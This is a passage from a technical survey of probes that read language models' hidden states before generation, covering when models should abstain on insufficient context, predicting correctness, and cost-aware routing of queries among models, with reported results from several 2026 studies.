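| Mean-difference direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
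| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

LoRA is the best choice when the operator has labels for the documents the system will handle. On new datasets, both trained methods did worse than asking the model, while the direction lost only 2.3 points. Luo and colleagues think training on labels makes a method learn features of the source dataset that are unrelated to sufficiency.

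Luo and colleagues gave the direction an advantage in this comparison by resetting its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, which needs no labels, while the trained methods kept their original decision rule. In a related experiment, they trained an editing network to abstain on MuSiQue and tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a situation continues. Resetting the network's threshold raised accuracy from 68.2% to 74.4%, and they concluded that most of the loss on new data came from the decision rule. The network still did worse than a plain prompt with a reset threshold, which scored 78.4%. The same correction might have narrowed the gaps in the table.

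The median works as a threshold only because exactly half of the questions in these datasets are unanswerable. It makes the system decline about half of the questions, so the number of answerable questions it declines must about equal the number of unanswerable ones it lets through. At 80.2% accuracy, the probe wrongly declines about 20% of answerable questions and lets through about 20% of unanswerable ones. If only 5% of an operator's questions lacked an answer, a median threshold would still decline half of all questions.

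The benefit also depends on how well the model already declines. Luo and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reply "unanswerable" and counted how often it either answered correctly or rightly declined. On RepLiQA, adding the direction raised this share from 62.2% to 79.7%, close to the 81.6% that perfect abstention would have given. The share fell from 82.6% to 81.4% on SQuAD 2.0 and barely changed on the two versions of MuSiQue. The direction helped the 1.5-billion-parameter version on all four datasets. This measure doesn't separate avoided errors from lost answers, so a small net change could include many of both.

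### Answering better and declining in the same pass

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers. They trained the editing network on correct answers, and it added a vector to the hidden states at three middle layers. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 51% to 73% on a test of choosing the more plausible of two explanations.

But the edits change the hidden states used to compute the direction's score. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they lowered the direction's AUROC from 0.962 to 0.913 on the explanation test and from 0.919 to 0.836 on HellaSwag. The obvious solution is to process the prompt twice, once with the edits to produce the answer and once without them to score the passage, but this doubles the number of passes.

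To avoid the second pass, the researchers trained a small function M to recover the unedited hidden state from the edited one, by minimising

‖M(h_edited) − h_unedited‖²

Training uses pairs of hidden states from the same prompt, with and without the edits, so this step needs no labels for whether a passage is sufficient. The direction then scores M(h_edited). On HellaSwag, M raised the AUROC to 0.888, recovering 63% of the loss. The repair matters most for small models, since the edits lowered the AUROC by only 0.016 at 7 billion parameters.

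On the explanation test, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model responded correctly to 37.5% of items, counting both correct choices and justified abstentions. The edits alone raised this to 59.0%, and the direction alone raised it to 56.0%. Together they reached 75.3% in a single pass, the same as with two passes. This was 5.5 points higher than without the repair.

These percentages come from favourable conditions. With this threshold, the system declined exactly one item in four, the true share of unanswerable items. The researchers also made the unanswerable items by replacing text, which leaves traces that a probe can pick up without judging whether the context is sufficient. The datasets with human labels are a better test. Across three model sizes, three editing methods and four datasets, the single-pass system came within 3 points of the two-pass one in 34 of 36 cases and beat the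 unmodified model in 31.

### Reading the decision from the output

At the end of prefill, the model has already computed a logit (a score before conversion to a probability) for every token that could begin its answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used these logits to find out whether the model was about to answer or decline. They listed the tokens that open replies such as "Unsure" or "Don't know", and defined a margin:

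Δ = (highest logit among all other tokens) − (highest logit among the abstention tokens)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases, so an operator can usually tell before generating a reply whether the model will decline.

The margin also helps indicate whether the model should decline. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of questions with no definite answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. Yet the models were about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions and declined 32% of the answerable ones.

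To find out why, the researchers looked for the components of each model that influence the margin most. Typically, about 5% of the components they examined had most of the effect. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards declining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Making the second group up to three times as strong reduced wrongful answers from 30% to 20% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%, which is the same trade-off an operator gets by moving a threshold.

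Nguyen and colleagues got better decisions by training a small neural network on these parts' separate contributions to the margin, which makes the network a pre-generation probe. Its average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The system declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. The reported averages imply that half of the test questions were unanswerable. If so, the system answered about 25% of the unanswerable questions, down from about 30%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more of the answerable questions, with a smaller reduction in made-up answers.

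The same number of randomly chosen parts gave an accuracy of only 69.4%, so the choice of parts mattered. But HaMI, an earlier detector that reads whole hidden states, averaged 79.2%, so an operator could get most of the improvement without locating a circuit. On two datasets it wasn't trained on, the new probe beat the margin for all twelve models tested, by 6.9 points on average. The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary context, so it doesn't test whether the method would catch a factual error such as a wrong birth year.

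### When the problem is too hard

The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues was close to useless on mathematics word problems, where the direction and its threshold classified with 50% accuracy. When the researchers fitted a new direction on the word problems themselves, it reached 65% to 67%, so some signal was present. The trivia direction predicted success on simple sums well, which suggests that numbers alone were not the obstacle. Word problems require several steps of reasoning, and whether a model will complete them seems to have little to do with whether it recognises a fact.

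The models got only 11% to 44% of these problems right, and the researchers did not use prompts designed for reasoning, so the result is limited evidence about models that reason at length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the correctness label depends on the available computation. Kirin tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, using problems from the same mathematics benchmark. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that could be graded were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token limit would partly learn which solutions are long.

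Kirin's main experiment tested a probe on synthetic logic puzzles. The probe reads the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, so it is not a pre-generation probe. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 when the reasoning had not yet stated an answer, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens.

The probe may only have been detecting how hard each puzzle was. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Kirin therefore also compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle. The probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. A pre-generation probe cannot distinguish two attempts at the same prompt, because they share the same hidden states at the end of prefill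 and so get the same score. At best, it can estimate how often the model succeeds on a question.

In Kirin's test of abstention, a correctness probe raised accuracy on the accepted answers by 4.2 points at 70% coverage. But agreement among several complete answers to the same question was just as useful, and adding the early probe to it gave no measurable improvement. The probe's possible advantage is that it doesn't require the model to generate those extra answers.

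### Training the model to decline

The main alternative to a separate probe is to train the model itself to say "I don't know". *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at equal coverage, because a model can look more reliable just by answering fewer questions. The strongest of the three training methods tested was TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

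At a fixed coverage c, there are two ways to reduce the error rate r. The model can answer more questions correctly, or it can choose better which ones to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c)·G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

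Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system declines 30, of which 24 would have been wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects a net 5 of those answers, 11 errors remain, or 16%. The second system looks better at abstaining, although it was no better than the first at choosing which questions to decline.

This is roughly what happened with TruthRL. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. Semantic entropy, a separate method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, did equally well, with 84.6%. With either method, the original model would have correctly answered about one in six of the declined questions. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

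Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a separate probe. At the coverage of TruthRL's default version, the average error rates were:

| System | Average error rate on answered questions |
|---|---|
| Original model with a probe | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Model trained for accuracy, with a probe | 26.0% |

The last system beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, some of which used versions of TruthRL with other rewards for abstaining. The result varied by model. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA at 72.7% coverage, TruthRL would give 609 correct and 118 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The accuracy-trained model with a probe would give 599 correct and 128 wrong, and the original model with a probe would give 558 correct and 169 wrong.

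A separate probe is therefore useful more for its adjustable threshold than for its accuracy. Even retraining barely changed coverage in TruthRL, where Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of the TriviaQA questions with rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for abstaining. An operator can add a probe to such a model, but the probe can only reduce coverage further, because it cannot recover answers the model has already withheld.

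The probe in this study judges the finished answer, so the system has already used the computation needed to generate it. Zhang and colleagues did not test a probe that reads only the prompt, which would avoid that computation but have less information. They also found that training for accuracy can weaken a model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe remained fairly stable because they refitted it after training, and an operator who updates a model should also refit the probe.

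## How can a probe choose which model answers?

An operator who routes with a probe has to choose which model runs the prefill that the probe reads. This choice determines whether the pool can include closed models and how much computation the system discards when it sends a query to another model.

### A probe for every model

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five models in a pool built for mathematics problems. The pool contained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model; and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which the router treats as three separate models.

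To create the training labels, each option answers every training problem five times, and the label is 1 if the most common answer is correct. Probes that predict the share of correct answers need more samples. If a model's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from five answers has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 50 answers. To limit computation, the researchers collected 50 answers per problem only from the small Qwen models, and five from GPT-OSS-20B. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) applies a similar method to problems in several languages and also uses five answers per problem.

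Lugoloobi and colleagues then choose the layer and token position on held-out problems and calibrate the scores with Platt scaling. When a new problem arrives, every model in the pool processes the prompt, and the router picks the option with the highest value of

p − λ·c

Here p is the option's estimated chance of success, and c is its average cost on the training problems, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. λ sets how much cost matters. This is the earlier rule, V·p − cost, divided by V, so a larger λ means a correct answer is worth less. With λ = 0.1, an option that costs 1 must be at least 9 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that costs 0.1.

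The table shows results on the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a set of competition math problems, with costs based on a hosting company's prices. The oracle router is a hypothetical router that has advance information on which models will answer each question correctly.

| Option | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
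| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Oracle router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ = 0.1, the router matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the most expensive option, at about 70% lower cost. It sent 40% of the problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and only 1% to high effort. Medium effort alone cost slightly less than the router and scored 0.7 points lower. With λ = 0, the router ignores cost and picks the option with the highest estimated chance of success. It was then more accurate than any option used alone, which is possible because the options fail on different problems.

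On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, the router again matched high effort's accuracy of 93.3%. The reported saving is 37%, although the reported costs, $1.15 versus $1.75, work out to 34%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one more mistake would have lowered accuracy by over 3 points. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the router matched the 94.5% accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone but cost more, at $0.47 versus $0.43.

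A probe on hidden states is also not always the best source of these estimates. In *ScoutRoute* (2026), routing by probe score had an accuracy of 63.2%, while routing by a simpler confidence measure, the mean log-probability of a model's tokens, had an accuracy of 65.0%. Random routing reached 35.4% and an oracle 82.7%.

The main drawback of this design is that every candidate model has to process every prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this adds little cost, since processing a prompt costs far less than generating a long solution. But the operator must keep all the models running, and none of them can be closed-weight models.

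### What happens when the model reasons for longer

For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's average AUROC across three datasets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The three datasets behave very differently, but a consistent drop would be a serious problem for routers, because the most expensive option would also be the least predictable.

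| Dataset | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

AIME accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the average. At high effort, the model got only two of the 30 AIME problems wrong, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. On MATH, the largest dataset, longer reasoning did not reduce the probe's performance. The decline on AMC is harder to dismiss because it was measured on almost 3,000 problems.

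As a proposed remedy, Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and got an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. They take this as a sign that the information is still there in a nonlinear form. The same caution applies here, because the whole improvement comes from AIME, where AUROC rose to 0.858. On MATH and GSM8K, the neural network did worse than the linear probe.

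AMC also provides some evidence about why prediction might get harder, because its problems have difficulty scores based on how well students did. At all three effort levels, a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B predicted these scores with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. The correlation with the model's own success rate was lower, and fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as effort increased. The end-of-prompt hidden state therefore seems to represent how hard a problem is for people much better than whether the model will solve it with a long chain of reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B also writes more on problems that students find hard, even when it solves them reliably.

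Part of the fall may be statistical. The model solves 84% of the AMC problems at high effort, up from 60% at low effort, and with only five samples per problem, many of the measured success rates are tied at 100%. A probe cannot rank tied problems correctly. Even so, at every effort level the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did.

### The small model checks itself first

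An operator with one small and one large model can avoid running both prefills on every query. The small model runs its prefill first and answers if the probe's score is high enough. Otherwise the query goes to the large model, which can be a closed model, and only the small model's prefill is wasted.

Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, built such a system around the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They argue that the last token's hidden state serves mainly to produce the next word, so it may not be the best place to look for signs of failure. They therefore add an extra token after the prompt and train the model to use it only for predicting success. Causal attention lets this token draw on the whole prompt but prevents the prompt tokens from drawing on it. Within each layer, the method changes some of the matrix multiplications to

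HW + M ⊙ (H·BA)

H contains the tokens' hidden states, and W is the original weight matrix. B and A are thin matrices learned in training, and their product is a small correction to W. The mask M is 1 for the extra token and 0 for all others, so the correction affects only the extra token. A linear classifier reads that token's final hidden state. The system leaves the token out of the cache and starts decoding from the last real token, so the model's answers stay the same. Unlike a probe on a frozen model, this method also trains how the model processes the extra token.

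The table gives AUROCs for three predictors of whether Qwen3-8B will succeed. DeBERTa-v3-large is a separate text classifier with 435 million parameters. The general questions come from two knowledge benchmarks and GSM8K, while HotpotQA supplies several passages with each question. Another language model graded the replies to the chat prompts, which have no answer key.

| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA | Chat prompts |
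|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, reading the text | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.863 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 | – |
| Extra token with its own weights | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.901 |

An ordinary last-token classifier provides most of the improvement over DeBERTa. The extra token raises AUROC by a further 0.02 on general questions and 0.05 on HotpotQA, but only with the correction matrices. Without them, the trained token and classifier reached an AUROC of 0.857 on general questions, lower than the ordinary classifier.

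HotpotQA prompts average about 1,500 tokens, and Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues note that classifiers like DeBERTa usually read only 512. When they limited their method to the first 512 tokens, its AUROC fell to 0.778, so more than half of its advantage on this dataset comes from reading the rest of the prompt. Using only the first 24 of 36 layers was less harmful, at least on general questions, where the AUROC was 0.879.

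In a router that escalated to Qwen3-32B, the method made an average of 30% fewer calls to the large model than the DeBERTa router on general questions and 41% fewer on HotpotQA, across settings where the two routers were equally reliable. The estimated waiting time fell by 15% and 18%, respectively. But this measure of reliability counts only the small model's errors, as if the large model were always right, so sending every query to the large model would score 100%. That assumption can be far from true. In the Gemma results discussed earlier, the larger model failed on about two-thirds of the problems that the smaller one got wrong.

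Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, use a probe called ProbeDirichlet on Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to call GPT-5. The probe averages the hidden states of all prompt tokens at each layer and then combines the layers:

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α_L z_L

Here z_l is the average for layer l, and the weights α_l are positive and add up to 1. A linear classifier turns z into a score. During training, the weights are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters β_l determine the average weight of each layer. With three layers and parameters of 1, 1 and 2, the average weights are 25%, 25% and 50%, but individual draws differ. The randomness makes the classifier less likely to rely on only a few layers, and training adjusts the parameters to give the most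 useful layers more weight. After training, the probe uses the average weights.

ProbeDirichlet's layer weighting raised mean AUROC very little, from 0.680 with equal weights to 0.687, and Wu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Combining layers mattered more, since averaging tokens from only the final layer gave 0.539.

The training data mattered even more. A probe trained only on general instructions was no better than guessing on mathematics and knowledge questions, with an AUROC of 0.49 on both. Adding 4,000 training examples of each type of question raised the AUROC to 0.66 on mathematics and 0.68 on knowledge questions, without hurting performance on general instructions. An operator with mixed traffic therefore needs labelled examples of each main type of query.

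*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends self-checking to four sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. It fine-tunes the models to make their success easier to predict. A prefill probe then skips any size that is likely to fail, and a second probe reads each finished answer and decides whether to accept it or try the next size. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system got 81.8% right, compared with 69.4% and 69.7% for two older cascades that check only finished answers. All three took between 11 and 12 seconds per question. On a second medical dataset, the new system was faster but only half a percentage point more accurate. Because the systems also differ in their fine-tuning and answer checks, these comparisons don't show how much the prefill probe contributes.

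### One encoder for every model

Varshney and colleagues route queries without running any candidate model. A small neural network uses the encoder's hidden states to predict the success of each candidate, including closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

The encoder's last-token hidden state contains thousands of numbers, which is a lot for only about 10,000 training questions. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to between 50 and 300. It finds the directions along which the training questions' hidden states differ most and keeps only each question's position along those directions.

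To choose the layer, Varshney and colleagues calculate its Fisher separability:

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

The vectors μ₁ and μ₀ are the average positions of the questions that the target gets right and wrong, and tr Σ₁ and tr Σ₀ are the total variances within those two groups. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a total variance of 4, J is 2²/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If the variances fall to 1, J rises to 2, because the groups overlap less. The system uses the layer with the highest J.

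Choosing a layer this way works almost as well as training a classifier at every layer and keeping the best one, but the choice of layer has only a small effect. The method raised the mean AUROC by 0.002 to 0.021 compared with using a random layer from the upper half of the encoder.

The reduced features go into a neural network called SharedTrunkNet. All the targets share its first layers, and it outputs a separate success probability for each one. Because of the shared layers, training on one target's results can improve the network's predictions for the others. Varshney and colleagues train ten copies from different random starting points and average the predictions of the best five.

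The router then picks the target with the highest value of λ·p − (1 − λ)·cost, so cost has no effect when λ = 1. It estimates cost from the prompt's length, the target's prices and the target's median answer length, whereas Milios and Pal predict the answer length for each query.

Varshney and colleagues tested the system on three pools. The frontier pool has 11 large models and the small pool has 20 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The mixed pool has nine models, ranging from GPT-OSS-20B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

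| | Frontier pool | Small pool | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single model | 65.4% | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of an oracle router | 89.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Router's gain over the best single model | 10.9 points | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Share of the gap to the oracle closed | 45.6% | 20.4% | 17.3% |
| Cost saved against the most expensive model | 74.3% | 64.2% | 29.3% |
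| Questions on which the models disagree | 61.5% | 86.0% | 34.7% |

The most expensive model is not always the best one. In the frontier pool, the best single model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and routing cost 51% less than using that model for every question. A router that used text embeddings instead of hidden states also improved accuracy by 8.3, 2.7 and 1.1 points in the three pools, so much of the gain doesn't depend on hidden states.

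SharedTrunkNet itself may not be necessary either. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a much simpler method, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the encoder for both. The simple method finds the 100 past prompts whose hidden states are most similar to the new prompt's and chooses the model that did best on them, after allowing for cost. The paper tests the methods on types of task missing from the training data and scores them by accuracy minus a cost penalty, averaged over 13 penalties. On the RouterBench dataset, the simple method scored 0.701 and SharedTrunkNet 0.695. On a second dataset, SPROUT, the simple method scored 0.773 and SharedTrunkNet 0.783.

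Using hidden states improved the simple method's results in this test. When it searched for similar prompts with a text embedding instead, it scored 0.662 on RouterBench, no better than always using one model. Text embeddings group prompts mainly by topic and source, but questions on the same topic may need different skills. Hidden states more often matched prompts that required the same form of answer, such as a choice between options, although this explains only part of their advantage.

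### Why another model's hidden states can work better

Another model's hidden states can predict whether a model will succeed better than its own do, even though its own could show whether it has recalled a fact. In Varshney and colleagues' mixed pool, the hidden states of Qwen3.5-122B predicted GPT-OSS-120B's success with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.804 for GPT-OSS-120B's own. The difference was larger for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 30B, at 0.883 compared with 0.750.

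*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to how often models succeed and fail on the same questions. In tests of three models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. With 80% agreement, a probe that perfectly predicted the encoder's own success would also be right about the target on 80% of questions, even if the encoder's hidden states contained no information specific to the target.

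To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own hidden states now predicted better. Their advantage in AUROC, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034 when the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter encoder. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model retrieving facts. On mathematics, the target's hidden states had no advantage, probably because the difficulty lies in the structure of the problem, which any model can detect.

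Agreement explains how another model's hidden states can predict as well as the target's own. To predict better, they must also represent the shared difficulty more clearly. Varshney and colleagues suggest that good encoders spread information over many directions, which they measure by effective dimensionality:

d = (Σσ_i)² / Σσ_i²

where σ_i is the variance along direction i. If 100 directions have equal variance, d is 100, and if one direction has nearly all the variance, d is close to 1. With a higher d, they argue, PCA should lose less of the relevant information. They also expect an encoder to work better if its hidden states do not all point in nearly the same direction. Both ideas are plausible, but within an encoder, the layers that score highest on these measures are often not the ones that predict success best. The evidence is also only correlational.

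A larger encoder is not always better. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B performed almost equally as encoders for the mixed pool, with mean AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.822. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-1.7B's success slightly less well than the smaller model predicted its own, with AUROCs of 0.838 and 0.842. An operator therefore has to compare several encoders on recorded results from the pool it uses.

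### Why the gain shrinks when the models agree

A router can beat the best single model only on questions that model gets wrong and another gets right. It also sends some questions that the best model would have answered correctly to a model that gets them wrong. Its net gain is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number it introduces.

In the mixed pool, all nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions and all were wrong on another 12.8%, so the choice of model could not affect the result on these. The best single model was right on 82.2% of the test questions, and an oracle that picked a correct model whenever there was one was right on 89.4%. Routing could therefore gain at most about 7 questions in 100 over the best model, and the router gained a net 1.2. In the frontier pool, the possible gain was about 24 in 100, which left much more room for imperfect predictions.

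Disagreement among models does not guarantee a large gain from routing. The models in the small pool disagreed on 86.0% of the questions, yet the router gained only 4.2 points. With 20 models, at least one is likely to differ from the rest, and some correct answers will be luck. If each model had an independent 10% chance of guessing the answer to a question, at least one would be right 88% of the time. An oracle router's score includes all these lucky guesses, but no probe could predict which model would guess correctly. A large gap between the router and the oracle can therefore overstate the gain possible from better predictions.

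Shared failures can also come from a faulty answer key. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 both answered "taiga" to a question about a biome with cold winters and pine forests. The answer key lists "deciduous forests", which is almost certainly wrong. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the benchmark's errors as well as the model's.

Agreement between models limits how much routing can improve accuracy, but it can make cheap models more useful. The router should choose the cheapest model when all of them would answer correctly, as they did on more than half of the mixed pool's questions. The reported saving for that pool is still the smallest of the three, apparently because the table describes the router near its most accurate setting, which gives little weight to cost. An operator with a pool like this would do better to choose a setting that keeps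 the best model's accuracy at a lower cost.

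## Can a probe set how much computation a query gets?

Three of the five options in Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics pool were one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort. An operator can also vary computation before an answer starts by switching a model's thinking (the reasoning text written before the answer) on or off, letting the model attempt a question several times, or fetching documents first. As with escalation to a larger model, extra computation is only worthwhile if it changes the result, so a low chance of success alone doesn't justify using more.

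| Decision | What the operator pays for | What the probe should estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort, or thinking on or off | A longer answer | Chance of success and expected length at each setting |
| Number of attempts | Another complete answer each time | Gain from the next attempt |
| Retrieving documents | A search and a longer prompt | Chance of success with the documents minus the chance without them |

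### Pricing a query by its expected length

An operator knows what a model charges per token but not how many tokens it will write. Varshney and colleagues' router assumes each model's median length, while Milios and Pal train a length probe for each candidate on the hidden states of their small scout model. The system joins the vectors from eight of the scout's layers into one input h, and the probe predicts the logarithm of the answer's length:

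log ℓ = w·h + b

The logarithm keeps a few enormous answers from dominating the fit. Converting back from logarithms tends to underestimate the average length, so Milios and Pal multiply the result by a correction calculated from the training errors. The expected cost is then

cost = r_in·n_in + r_out·ℓ

where n_in is the number of prompt tokens, and r_in and r_out are the candidate's prices per input and output token. The router picks the candidate with the highest V·p − cost, as before.

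The pool has five candidates: GPT-OSS-20B at low and medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model. Consider a programming problem and two of these, GPT-OSS-20B at low effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost Milios and Pal $0.134 and $0.084 per million output tokens. The other numbers here are invented, and the example ignores the cost of the prompt. The chances of success are 0.50 and 0.90, and a correct answer is worth 0.1 cents. For 1,000 queries like this one, the rule gives:

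| | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of correct answers | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| Cost at median length | $0.09 (700 tokens each) | $0.42 (5,000 tokens each) |
| Value minus cost | $0.41 | **$0.48** |
| Cost at predicted length | $0.13 (1,000 tokens each) | $0.84 (10,000 tokens each) |
| Value minus cost | **$0.37** | $0.06 |

A router that uses median lengths picks DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but one that uses the length probe picks GPT-OSS-20B because the probe predicts an unusually long answer. The reverse can happen on an easier problem. With chances of 0.80 and 0.95, GPT-OSS-20B wins at median prices by $0.71 to $0.53, but if the predicted lengths are only 300 and 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wins by $0.87 to $0.76. Switches to DeepSeek-V4-Flash were more common in the experiments. Depending on the dataset, 19% to 38% of problems moved to DeepSeek-V4-Flash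 because the probe expected short answers, and 9% to 18% moved to the cheap candidate because it expected long ones.

### What the length probe saves

Milios and Pal tested the router on nine datasets. They compared its cost with that of a median-price router at equal accuracy, and gave both routers the same success predictions. They also calculated how much a router would save if it used the actual length of every answer. The last column compares the length probe with a simpler method that estimates length from the five success scores alone.

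| Dataset | Saving with perfect cost knowledge | Saving with the length probe | Probe's saving over length from success scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40% | 28% | 3% |
| APPS (programming) | 34% | 17% | −2% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 36% | 9% | −1% |
| BigCodeBench (using software libraries) | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 52% | 32% | −3% |
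| AIME (competition mathematics) | 29% | 15% | 4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 61% | 33% | 15% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 38% | 24% | 23% |

The savings are significant on eight datasets, but the programming sets have only 266 to 421 test problems each, so their estimates are rough. On LiveCodeBench, the 95% interval for the savings runs from 14% to 36%. The router reached 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy there for 49% of the cost of using that model on every query, while the median-price router needed 69%.

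The saving depends on having a cheap candidate that solves a good share of the problems. Without GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, the saving fell from 28% to 6.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 32% to 16% on Omni-MATH. It also depends on using reasoning models as candidates. With five non-reasoning models on the same problems, the probe saved 12% on LiveCodeBench, 7% on Omni-MATH and 1% on MMLU-Pro. The non-reasoning models' costs vary less, and some of the variation is hard to predict. For example, Llama 3.1 8B ran to its 16,000-token limit on 9% to 12% of mathematics problems, usually because it was repeating itself.

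With length labels for only 20 problems, the probe still kept between 51% and 81% of its saving on the five datasets tested. Savings stopped growing once the scout reached about 1.7 billion parameters.

### Why hard problems are long in some subjects only

Answer length depends mostly on the problem. When a candidate model answered the same problems repeatedly, differences between problems accounted for 71% to 99% of the variance in log length. Problems that get long answers from one model also tend to get long answers from the others.

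To test whether these are the hard problems, Milios and Pal measured a problem's difficulty by how often the other candidates solved it. Difficulty explained about half of the variation in the log of a candidate's length on LiveCodeBench, AIME and CodeContests, and about a third on Omni-MATH and APPS. It explained less than a fifth on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, BigCodeBench and the knowledge datasets.

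A likely reason is that a hard mathematics or programming problem takes more steps and more failed attempts to solve. A knowledge question can be hard because the model never learned a fact, in which case there may be little to work through. Another may be easy but need a long calculation. This would explain the last column of the table. In mathematics and programming, an operator who already has success probes gains little from a separate length probe. On MMLU-Pro the length probe is worth having, although it achieves only 40% of the possible saving.

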